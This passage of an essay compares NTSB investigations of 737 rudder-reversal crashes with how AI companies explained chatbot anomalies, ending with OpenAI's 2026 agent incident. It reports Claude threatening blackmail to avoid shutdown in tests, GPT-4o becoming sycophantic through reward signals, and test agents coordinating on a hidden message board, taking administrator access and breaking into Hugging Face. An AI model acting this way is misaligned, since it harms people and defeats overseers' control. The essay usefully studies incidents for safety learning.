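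On 16 July 1992, during the investigation, a United captain was checking the rudder of another 737 on the ground in Chicago when the left pedal jammed about a quarter of the way down. In the laboratory, engineers found that that aircraft's hydraulic unit could move the rudder opposite to the pilot's command. Investigators then tested the matching valve from Flight 585, but its dimensions ruled out that kind of reversal.

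The Board adopted its report in December 1992, with the words "for Undetermined Reasons" in the title. It "could not identify conclusive evidence to explain the loss" of the aircraft. It named a rudder fault and a rotor as possible causes but did not settle on either, because the pilots could easily have countered any of the rudder faults it had found, and scientists knew too little about rotors to tell whether one had caused the crash.

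### Two more aircraft

On 8 September 1994 another 737, USAir Flight 427, went out of control near Pittsburgh and crashed, killing all 132 people on board. The sky was clear and the air was smooth, apart from the wake of another aircraft. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* (1999) reports that the flight data recorder logged 13 measurements. Rudder position was again not among them, because federal rules did not require it.

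On 9 June 1996, Eastwind Airlines Flight 517 was descending towards Richmond, Virginia, when it swung and rolled sharply to the right. The captain pushed hard on the left rudder pedal, which felt stiffer than normal, and used the wing controls and extra engine power to keep the aircraft under control until the problem stopped. Because the aircraft landed safely, investigators had an intact rudder system to examine and two pilots who could describe what had happened. But the cockpit voice recorder held only about 30 minutes of sound, and it kept running after the incident and recorded over the sound from it.

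| | United 585 | USAir 427 | Eastwind 517 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 1991 | 8 September 1994 | 9 June 1996 |
| Deaths | 25 of 25 on board | 132 of 132 | 0 of 53 |
| Measurements on the flight recorder | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Cockpit voice recording | Poor | Excellent | Overwritten |
| Rudder valve | Too damaged to measure | Fit for testing | Fit for testing |

### How the valve could reverse

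A single hydraulic unit moves the 737's rudder, and a valve inside the unit controls which way the fluid pushes. The valve has two metal slides, one inside the other, in a close-fitting housing. In the valve from Flight 427, the gap between the outer slide and the housing was as narrow as 0.00013 inches (0.0033 mm). The two slides were meant to make the valve safer, because if the outer one stuck open, the inner one could move the other way and cancel its effect.

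In 1996, on the advice of an outside technical panel, investigators tested whether extreme temperatures could make the valve jam. They chilled the unit from Flight 427 to about −40°F (−40°C) and fed in hydraulic fluid at 170°F (77°C). A new unit worked normally in the same test, but the one from Flight 427 jammed in August and again in October. When engineers took it apart, they found no marks from the jamming, and it still passed the manufacturer's acceptance test.

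Nobody present at the October testing saw the unit reverse. Boeing's engineers became suspicious when they went through the data afterwards, so they jammed the outer slide of a new valve. They found that a hard push on the pedal could then bend the linkage inside the unit just enough for the inner slide to travel too far. Fluid flowed the wrong way, and the rudder moved opposite to the command. In November the NTSB measured how far open the outer slide had to stick, in the more sensitive direction, before a unit would stall or reverse. It was 38% of full travel for a new unit, 17% for Eastwind's and 12% for the one from Flight 427.

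In June 1997 investigators felt the rudder reversal in a parked 737 with a jammed valve. One pushed the left pedal down hard, and it came back up steadily "no matter how hard I pushed". With the valve's slide stuck a quarter of the way open, the pedal returned to neutral once the investigator stopped pushing, but a pilot at 1,000 feet would be very unlikely to try that. With the slide stuck halfway, easing off did not stop the reversal.

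In the Chicago fault, the outer slide had moved too far, whereas in these tests it stuck to the housing and the inner slide moved too far. The valve from Flight 585 could therefore pass the 1992 tests and still have caused the crash. In March 1999 the Board concluded that a jam and reversal like the one in these tests had most likely caused the loss of Flight 427. In March 2001 it reached the same conclusion about Flight 585.

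### How firm the answer is

Both findings include the words "most likely", and the evidence has gaps. The unit from Flight 427 jammed in tests when the fluid was up to 180°F (100°C) hotter than the valve housing. On a test flight in December 1996, Boeing measured a difference of no more than 13°F (7°C). The Board never showed how the valve could jam in ordinary flight without leaving a mark. It suggested some combination of tight clearances, heat, dirt in the fluid and "other unknown factors".

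The physical evidence from Flight 585 is weaker still. Its valve was too damaged to measure, and the outer slide was in its neutral position during the fire after the crash. But the computer simulation that best matched the flight recorder data was run with the slide jammed fully open. The impact may have freed the slide, but no one can confirm that.

The Board could also match the recorder data by assuming that a pilot had steered the aircraft into the ground, or that a rotor had rolled it over. It rejected the first possibility because nothing in the captain's record or the voice recording supported it. It had stronger evidence against a rotor. Flight 585 would have had to stay inside one for eight seconds, and the low pressure there should have disturbed the altitude and airspeed readings, but they showed no disturbance. Boeing proposed a rotor spinning at 1.8 radians per second, while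 the strongest that scientists had documented in the area reached about 0.05.

Boeing did not accept the Board's reasoning about Flight 427 either. AVweb's *USAir 427* reports that the company argued a theory could become a "probable cause" only with "conclusive" and "decisive" evidence, while the pilots' union replied that some jams leave no marks. Boeing had a point, because the Board had been inconsistent about Flight 585. In 1992 it declined to name a cause because it lacked conclusive evidence, and in 2001 it settled for the most likely one. But by 2001 the Board also had a mechanism it could reproduce, a surviving crew whose account fitted that mechanism, and good measurements of the local winds. The explanation is convincing for the three events together, but for Flight 585 alone it depends heavily on the resemblance to the other two.

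### Keeping the question open

The NTSB could return to Flight 585 partly because its 1992 verdict, unlike the "maintenance" label on the shuttle's foam damage, left the question of cause open. It had considered a rudder fault but had not established one, so when early evidence from Flight 427 pointed to the rudder, it went back through everything it had collected on Flight 585. An FAA design review in 1995 also recommended that it investigate the two crashes together.

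The verdict was also public. Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S. Report* (1993), written for the industry, stated in its headline that investigators had found "No Conclusive Evidence". Even so, people can misremember an open verdict as a settled one. PlaneSafe's *737s*, a campaign page that commemorates the victims, states that the original investigation "blamed the 'wind'", but the text of the 1992 verdict shows that it did not.

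Investigators also needed preserved evidence they could re-examine. They studied the damaged valve from Flight 585 at up to 130 times magnification, analysed the strain in the captain's voice on the old cockpit tape, and ran the 1991 flight data through new simulation software. When the Board released the wreckage of Flight 427 to USAir in April 1995, it kept certain parts, including the rudder unit. The revealing temperature tests took place 16 months later. The Board's archive appears incomplete from outside, though. *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXII*, a blog post from Aviation Lessons Unlearned, reports that a search for archived material on Flight 585 found none available.

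It helped that the Board, rather than Boeing or the airlines, decided the probable cause. Boeing favoured an atmospheric rotor as the explanation for Flight 585. In its submission to the Board on Flight 427 (available online from the FAA, 2022), Boeing considered possible actions by the crew as well as rudder faults. Some researchers have proposed a similar independent investigator for AI. The Board still worked with Boeing, which supplied the aerodynamic models, hosted many of the tests and discovered the rudder reversal. The law bars lawyers from using the Board's reports in damages suits, which may make companies more willing to cooperate.

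A lawsuit nevertheless uncovered two engineering orders from 1966 that the investigation had missed. The valve's manufacturer, Parker Hannifin, wrote to the Board about them six days before the Board adopted its 1999 report. One order had changed the prototype's dimensions so that small variations between parts would "not cause reverse flow". Parker said the phrase probably referred to leakage, and that nobody had seen a true reversal until 1992. Even on that reading, the reason for a dimension in a critical valve had been in the files for 33 years, and the company found it only because lawyers asked.

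### Numbered recommendations

The Board numbers each recommendation, writes to the FAA about its progress, and records whether the response was acceptable. The investigation of Flight 585 produced seven:

| Number | Request to the FAA | Outcome on record by early 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| A-91-77 | Order checks of a bearing in the backup rudder system | Closed in 1993 as acceptable, although the FAA had dropped its proposed order |
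| A-92-57 | Study mountain winds at Colorado Springs by winter 1992 | Still open; scientists collected the data in 1997 |
| A-92-58 | Extend the study to other mountain airports | Still open, response unacceptable |
| A-92-118 to A-92-120 | Require valve tests, a preflight check and design changes to prevent reversal | Closed as acceptable in August 1994 |
| A-92-121 | Review similar valves on other aircraft | Closed as acceptable in June 1993 |

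The wind study shows the value of persistence. The FAA put off the work for lack of money and later cut it back, but the Board kept the item open and kept writing to the FAA about it. The measurements scientists finally made in 1997 became some of the best evidence against a rotor as the cause of the crash.

Closing an item can also create false comfort. In January 1994 the FAA ordered airlines to test their rudder units regularly until they could fit new valves. The Board marked its request for a redesign as closed on 11 August 1994, four weeks before Flight 427 crashed. The Board was not careless, because the FAA had done what it asked and the order dealt with the fault found in Chicago. But neither the Board nor the designers of the new valves knew about the other way the valve could reverse, so the new valves would probably not have saved Flight 427.

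A law now in force (published by GovInfo) requires the Board's chairman to review all open recommendations at least every five years and justify updating, closing or reissuing each one. NASA's Marshall center, by contrast, had treated a problem's age as a reason to close it.

Tracking keeps a recommendation on record but cannot make anyone act on it. The overwritten tape from Eastwind was an early example of a problem investigators still face. According to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, the Board issued recommendations on it in 2018 and repeated the need for longer recordings after a 2024 investigation in which relevant cockpit sound was again lost.

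### Reopening a case

The Board "never officially closes an investigation" and accepts new evidence from any interested person, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigation to remain open* (2015). Asking it to change a finding is harder, which keeps old cases from turning into endless appeals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Petitions for reconsideration or modification* (2006) already limited such petitions to those with new evidence or a demonstration that the Board was wrong. JD Supra's *NTSB Petitions for Reconsideration* describes a case in which the Board did revise its findings and the probable cause, for a 2018 business jet crash in Indiana.

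The way the Board corrected its report on Flight 585 is worth copying. It reissued the report with a bar in the margin beside new or revised passages, so a reader can see what investigators believed in 1992 and what changed their minds, including which tests had misled them.

The 1992 verdict left the question open, but 737s kept flying with a fault that nobody had identified, and the 132 people on Flight 427 died. More than 3,000 737s were in use when the 1999 findings came out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s*. FlightGlobal reported that airlines had refitted the US fleet by 2001. Better recorders might have helped investigators find the answer sooner, since data on the rudder and pedal positions could have shown whether the two had moved in opposite directions. The Board asked the FAA for more recorder measurements in February 1995, five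 months after the second crash.

The old file became useful because the same thing apparently happened twice more, to a very common aircraft. If the fault had been rarer, or if Eastwind had crashed too, Flight 585 might still be unexplained. We cannot tell from one solved case how many other "undetermined" verdicts could be resolved the same way.

### Reports from pilots

Warnings too minor for an accident investigation can go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which started in April 1976, after the 1974 crash of TWA Flight 514 prompted a review of air safety. The FAA says it funds the system and NASA runs it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report a hazard or mistake in confidence, and the FAA gives them limited immunity from penalties. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes NASA as a "disinterested intermediary", so that staff do not have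 to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them.

By 2023 the system had received more than two million reports, according to NASA (2023). At least two analysts read each report, according to the pilots' association AOPA, and they can send an alert if a hazard needs urgent attention. They remove anything that identifies the reporter before adding the report to the database. NASA (2016) counted about 6,200 alerts from about 1.37 million reports, or one in 220. The other reports can still help researchers look for a pattern among events that seemed minor at the time. The Board's report on Flight 427 has a section on ASRS accounts of aircraft that rolled or swung without a command.

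Voluntary reports are a poor guide to how often something happens. Reports of rudder trouble may double because the trouble has doubled, or because pilots have read about a crash and become twice as likely to report it. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with any statistic based only on the number of reports. A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret, because a pilot who mistakes a rudder fault for turbulence has no reason to report a fault.

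A report also contains only what somebody noticed and remembered. Five days after the Eastwind upset, the captain estimated that the aircraft had banked 25 to 30 degrees, but the flight recorder showed no more than about 15. Investigators could use the recorder to correct the estimate, and they could question the captain again two years later because they knew who the captain was. Someone who finds an ASRS report years later can usually do neither, because the confidentiality that persuades people to report also prevents investigators from contacting them again.

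## Strange chatbot behaviour since 2023: what was explained and what was not

After an airliner crash in the United States, the NTSB decides the probable cause, even if the manufacturer disagrees. In the chatbot cases below, the company that ran the model investigated, decided when to stop and chose how much to publish. The public learned a cause only if the company found one and was willing to share it. Six of the seven episodes happened in products that people were using, and Anthropic found the other in its own tests.

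| Episode | First report | Company's reply | Fix | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot insults users | Forum complaint, November 2022 | Long conversations can cause unexpected answers | Cap on conversation length | Partial: long conversations and mirrored tone |
| GPT-4 becomes "lazy" | Users, November 2023 | Not intentional; no update since 11 November | New version, January 2024 | None |
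| Google's Gemini tells a student to die | The student, November 2024 | A nonsensical response | Unspecified action | None at the time |
| GPT-4o flatters users | Testers, before the launch in April 2025 | Launching it was "the wrong call" | Return to the old version within days | Likely cause, May 2025 |
| Claude's answers get worse | Users, August 2025 | Bugs, not deliberate savings | Repairs in September 2025 | Yes, September 2025 |
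| OpenAI's models keep mentioning goblins | Users and staff, November 2025 | A side effect of training | Changes to training; an instruction to avoid the subject | Yes, April 2026 |
| Claude resorts to blackmail in tests | Anthropic, 2025 | Published the results | New safety training | Likely cause, May 2026 |

### Sydney and the complaint on the forum

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of people a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot, code-named Sydney. The chatbot insisted to one user that the year was 2022, and told another they had "not been a good user" for doubting it. Microsoft first replied, as NDTV reported, that an early preview could give unexpected answers for reasons such as the conversation's length or context. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails*, the company later added that it took "a lot of prompting"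 to produce such behaviour, and planned to add a switch between precise and creative answers. Microsoft also capped the length of conversations.

The cap dealt with a trigger, long conversations, but a root cause would also have to explain why they made this model hostile rather than vague or repetitive. Microsoft partly explained this in the same statement, writing that the model sometimes tried to reflect the tone of users' questions. That could explain why a provoked chatbot became rude, but the company did not say what in the model's training had led it to mirror tone.

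The behaviour also predated the launch. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* adds that a second user wanted the bot removed or completely fixed, and that the customer service agent did not understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, later said that "Sydney was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining".

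Parakhin may have sincerely believed this. The complaint had to pass from a public forum through customer service to the people building the product, and Broekema would expect much of the information to be lost between that many organisational units. Microsoft told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models, and that what it learned from testing had informed its later work. If the earlier model was different, the similar behaviour of the two models suggests a shared cause, but nobody outside Microsoft could investigate it.

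The forum thread, the earliest public evidence in the case, survives only because someone outside the company saved a copy. Fortune's readers could still open the original in February 2023. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, also linked to it, and added a note in July 2025 that the forum was offline and only an archived copy remained.

### Lazy GPT-4

In late November 2023, paying users of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, began to complain that it was avoiding work. When one company founder asked it for a list of calendar dates, it suggested using another tool. When asked for about 50 lines of code, it wrote a few examples and left the rest to the user. Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*, reported that two OpenAI employees had publicly blamed a known software bug for at least some of this. Matsakis also noted that shorter answers save OpenAI money,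 but found no evidence that the company had planned the change.

On 8 December OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that "model behavior can be unpredictable". Some readers thought this meant the model had changed by itself, which a stored model cannot do. OpenAI corrected this impression in a follow-up post, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, explaining that a fault might affect only some prompts and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice it. If so, the 11 November version could have been faulty from the start.

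The instructions a model is given, the software around it and the date can also change while the model stays the same. Rob Lynch, a developer, found that GPT-4 Turbo wrote shorter answers when told it was December than when told it was May. This led to a theory that the model had learned from human writing to slow down before the holidays. CIO Dive noted that some users had trouble reproducing the result.

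On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new version "intended to reduce cases of “laziness”" (OpenAI, *New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). The Decoder observed that the company gave no details of what it had fixed. In early February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy". *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) also quotes a December post in which the company explained that two training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities and rates of refusal. That is a reason to expect odd versions from time to time, but it does not identify what went wrong with the lazy one.

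Laziness is hard to measure because, as Matsakis observed, the model could still do the work and sometimes did when asked differently. Earlier in 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had measured a different change in ChatGPT by giving it the same problems three months apart. Its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from about 97% to under 3%. People who thought GPT-4 had become lazy had no similar set of old answers to compare, so they relied mostly on memory.

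A single bizarre reply is even harder to explain. In November 2024 Google's Gemini told a student to die. Google called the message nonsensical and said it had acted to prevent similar ones, but did not give a cause. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can end differently each time, and an outsider who fails to reproduce a message in a few tries learns almost nothing. If a model produces such a message once in every 1,000 runs of a conversation, someone who repeats it 100 times has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the message. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 3,000 runs.

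### The flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed the problem, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

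OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

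A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the candid answer wins. If user feedback makes up 40% of the score, the candid answer gets 6.8 (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5) and the flattering one 7.2, so training pushes the model towards flattery. This can happen even if nobody intends it and each signal is reasonable on its own.

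Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. Managers went ahead because the automated tests looked good and a small number of users had liked the new version in a trial. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process did not include a test for it. Thiokol's engineers had been in a similar position before the Challenger launch, when they had a worry they could not fully quantify and the review relied on figures.

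OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The return to the old version shows that something in the update was responsible, but not how much each change contributed. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The tests are more likely to last, because acting on testers' concerns depends on managers who still remember April 2025.

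Willison called OpenAI's first explanation of GPT‑4o's sycophancy, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second, longer explanation to a good report on a service outage.

### Three bugs in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Some suspected that the company was saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times, which Anthropic denied. The cause was three bugs in the systems that run the models. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, dates the first confirmed findings to 9 September and acknowledges user reports that helped to isolate the bugs. Anthropic published a full account on 17 September.

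The first bug, introduced on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

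The third issue is the most instructive about how labs forget. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each candidate and choosing among the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token occasionally went missing, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, mistakenly believing that they had fixed the underlying cause. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains that a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, and that the workaround had accidentally hidden this for eight months.

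The engineers remembered the workaround but had a wrong explanation for the fault behind it, so removing it looked like tidying up. A note that the cause was only suspected might have led them to test the code without the workaround first.

Finding the bugs took weeks because the symptoms differed between platforms, and the third bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic undid the change behind the third bug as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault in that model.

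The company promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems customers use. Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, noticed an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that fail if a known bug comes back.

Users complained again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the complaints came from three unrelated product changes, each affecting a different share of users on a different schedule. The faults were new, but their overlap again produced a confusing mix of symptoms.

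### Goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the increase did not look especially alarming, and the company found the cause only months later.

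Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and staff investigated again. "Nerdy", a personality users could choose in ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which means goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Investigators then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

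This did not explain why goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, which suggests that the habit had spread from that setting to others. OpenAI also reuses its models' answers as training examples, so a rewarded habit can feed back into later training. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many more goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

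OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit, so OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026), the public discovered that instruction one day before OpenAI published its explanation.

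Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a dangerous habit could spread in the same way. Because of the delay, a fault that staff had measured in one model got into the training of another. Someone had counted the words in November, when the question seemed trivial, and that count provided a useful baseline for the later increase.

### Blackmail, explained a year later

In 2025 tests, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to the email of a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In up to 96% of runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Anthropic published the results, but at first did not know what caused the behaviour.

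*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the behaviour. Training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. The behaviour might have spilled over from training on other skills. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, including stories about AI. The paper concludes that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for that generation was ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model was using software tools on its own.

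Several results support this. When the researchers gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, it behaved worse, as if its safety training applied only when it was playing the character of Claude. Training a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misconduct, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that a scaled-down version of the company's old safety training barely lowered the rate of misconduct in a smaller model.

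The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for where the behaviour originally came from. Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the source was internet text portraying AI as evil, and Palat led with that claim in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But good stories could reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so their success does not prove that text about evil AI caused it.

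The researchers also tried to fix this by training the model on scenarios like the test. Examples of the model behaving well lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%, but adding explanations of its values lowered it to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of fix makes misconduct harder to detect without removing much of it. An anomaly can therefore disappear from a company's tests while its cause remains. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well on the test with far less data, and carried over better to other situations.

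Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in the original test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other kinds of misconduct by models from several companies in new simulated scenarios.

### What the explained cases had in common

In every case with a published cause, investigators had something to compare the strange behaviour with. OpenAI could compare the flattering GPT-4o with the version it replaced, and responses in the Nerdy personality with ordinary ones. Anthropic could undo a server change and see whether the errors stopped, or retrain an old model in several ways and count the threats each version made. Microsoft had no earlier public version of its chatbot that behaved well. OpenAI presumably still had older versions of GPT-4, but the complaints that it was "lazy" described a range of problems and may have had more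 than one cause.

Comparison is much easier when an effect can be measured. A computer can count mentions of goblins, but flattery is harder to count, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. Even so, the change was so sudden and widespread that the company knew it should revert it without a precise measure.

The commercial damage an incident does is a poor guide to whether it gets explained. Bing's hostility embarrassed Microsoft at a major product launch, and the company quickly capped conversation length. The goblins did OpenAI little commercial harm, yet led to one of the most detailed explanations. Customer pressure seems to speed up the fix, and once the fix works, the company has less reason to pay for an investigation. The flattering update and the Claude bugs show that a damaging incident can still be properly explained, particularly when customers suspect the company of something worse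 than a bug.

Somebody also has to want to publish the findings. Anthropic wrote that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail test was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Most oddities have no such audience, and a company can leave them unpublished without withholding anything it has to disclose.

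The three cases without a published root cause began between 2022 and 2024, and the four with one began in 2025. OpenAI appears in both groups. Companies may have become more open or better at tracing faults, but seven well-known episodes are too few to establish a trend, and they leave out any that never became public.

### Retired models

Companies regularly retire old models to make room for new ones. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail, and the company acknowledges that researchers lose access too. Anthropic retired Haiku 3.5, the model in which it had confirmed the third bug, in February 2026. It retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June, 38 days after Kutasov and colleagues published their explanation of the blackmail. These dates apply to the platforms Anthropic runs, and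 some cloud partners set their own.

A transcript of a retired model shows what it wrote, but not how likely that answer was or whether a different instruction would have prevented it. To find out, someone has to run the model again, often thousands of times if the behaviour is rare. The NTSB could run tests on the chilled rudder unit from Flight 427 two years after the crash because it had kept the part. An outside researcher with a new theory about a retired chatbot has only transcripts to test it against, as if the NTSB had kept only the flight recorder data.

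A newer model is a poor substitute for the original because its makers have usually changed the training, and it may have learned about the incident from the internet. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, or their base models, because the initial training of both came before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have recognised the test from reading about it. Researchers can't be sure of this with models trained on later text, so old models become more valuable as evidence once an incident is famous.

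Outsiders can't study a model once it is retired, but the company can still investigate it as long as it keeps the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests. It called this a "small and low-cost first step". Keeping models available to the public is much more expensive, because the cost rises with each additional model.

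The commitment makes the loss reversible. If someone has a better theory about Opus 4 in 2030, Anthropic should be able to load the model and test it. Outsiders still need the company's permission. Anthropic has kept one retired model, Opus 3, available to paying users and, on request, to developers, but it declined to promise the same for other models in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi relays the criticism that the promise ends if the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. One argument against keeping everything is that a thief could steal the stored weights of a dangerous model.

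Weights alone would not preserve every kind of anomaly. The three bugs of 2025 were in the software and servers around Claude, so an investigator who loaded the same weights on repaired systems would find nothing wrong. Reproducing the bugs would also require the old code, settings and hardware, which the commitment does not mention. Anthropic also plans to write a report on each model it retires, including an interview with the model and the company's analysis of its deployment. That report would be a natural place to list unexplained behaviour, but Anthropic has not committed to including it.

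## OpenAI's agents in 2026: warnings passed over and an incident left undisclosed

Customers noticed most of the strange chatbot behaviour before the companies did. In 2026 OpenAI's own staff saw the first signs of a more serious problem, but what they knew did not reach the people who made the later decisions.

AI agents are models that complete tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had believed that the agents' test environment was closed off from the internet.

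OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also on sale to customers. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

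### Six weeks of warnings

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not access. It left a note on an internal service shared by many agents, asking any agent with the file to upload it. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but others found the note and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also accessed the internet without permission.

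Around that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or explained what it did with the information. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary released with the technical report, the leaders who dealt with the next stage in July were not aware of the board or its significance.

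A month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. They may not have realised how much access the agents had gained. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, but responders found the evidence of this only in July.

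Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service made it fail. The next day responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of administrator access. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials, repaired the weakness and reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had set up a new board and regained internet access, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

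| Date | Sign of trouble | Who knew | Decision | Where the knowledge went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agent seen using the board; forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not published | Not apparent to the leaders handling the July failure |
| 27 June | Network alert, traced to an evaluation and its message board | On-call responders | Let the evaluation continue | Board not apparent to the same leaders eight days later |
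| 5 July | Service fails; signs of administrator access | Responders and their leaders | Repair, then resume on 7 July | To JFrog, as a software weakness |
| 19 July | Alert about OpenAI's own systems | Responders | Stop the evaluation | To Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems. Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after that alert, and on 20 July they found evidence that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

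### Why the repair did not hold

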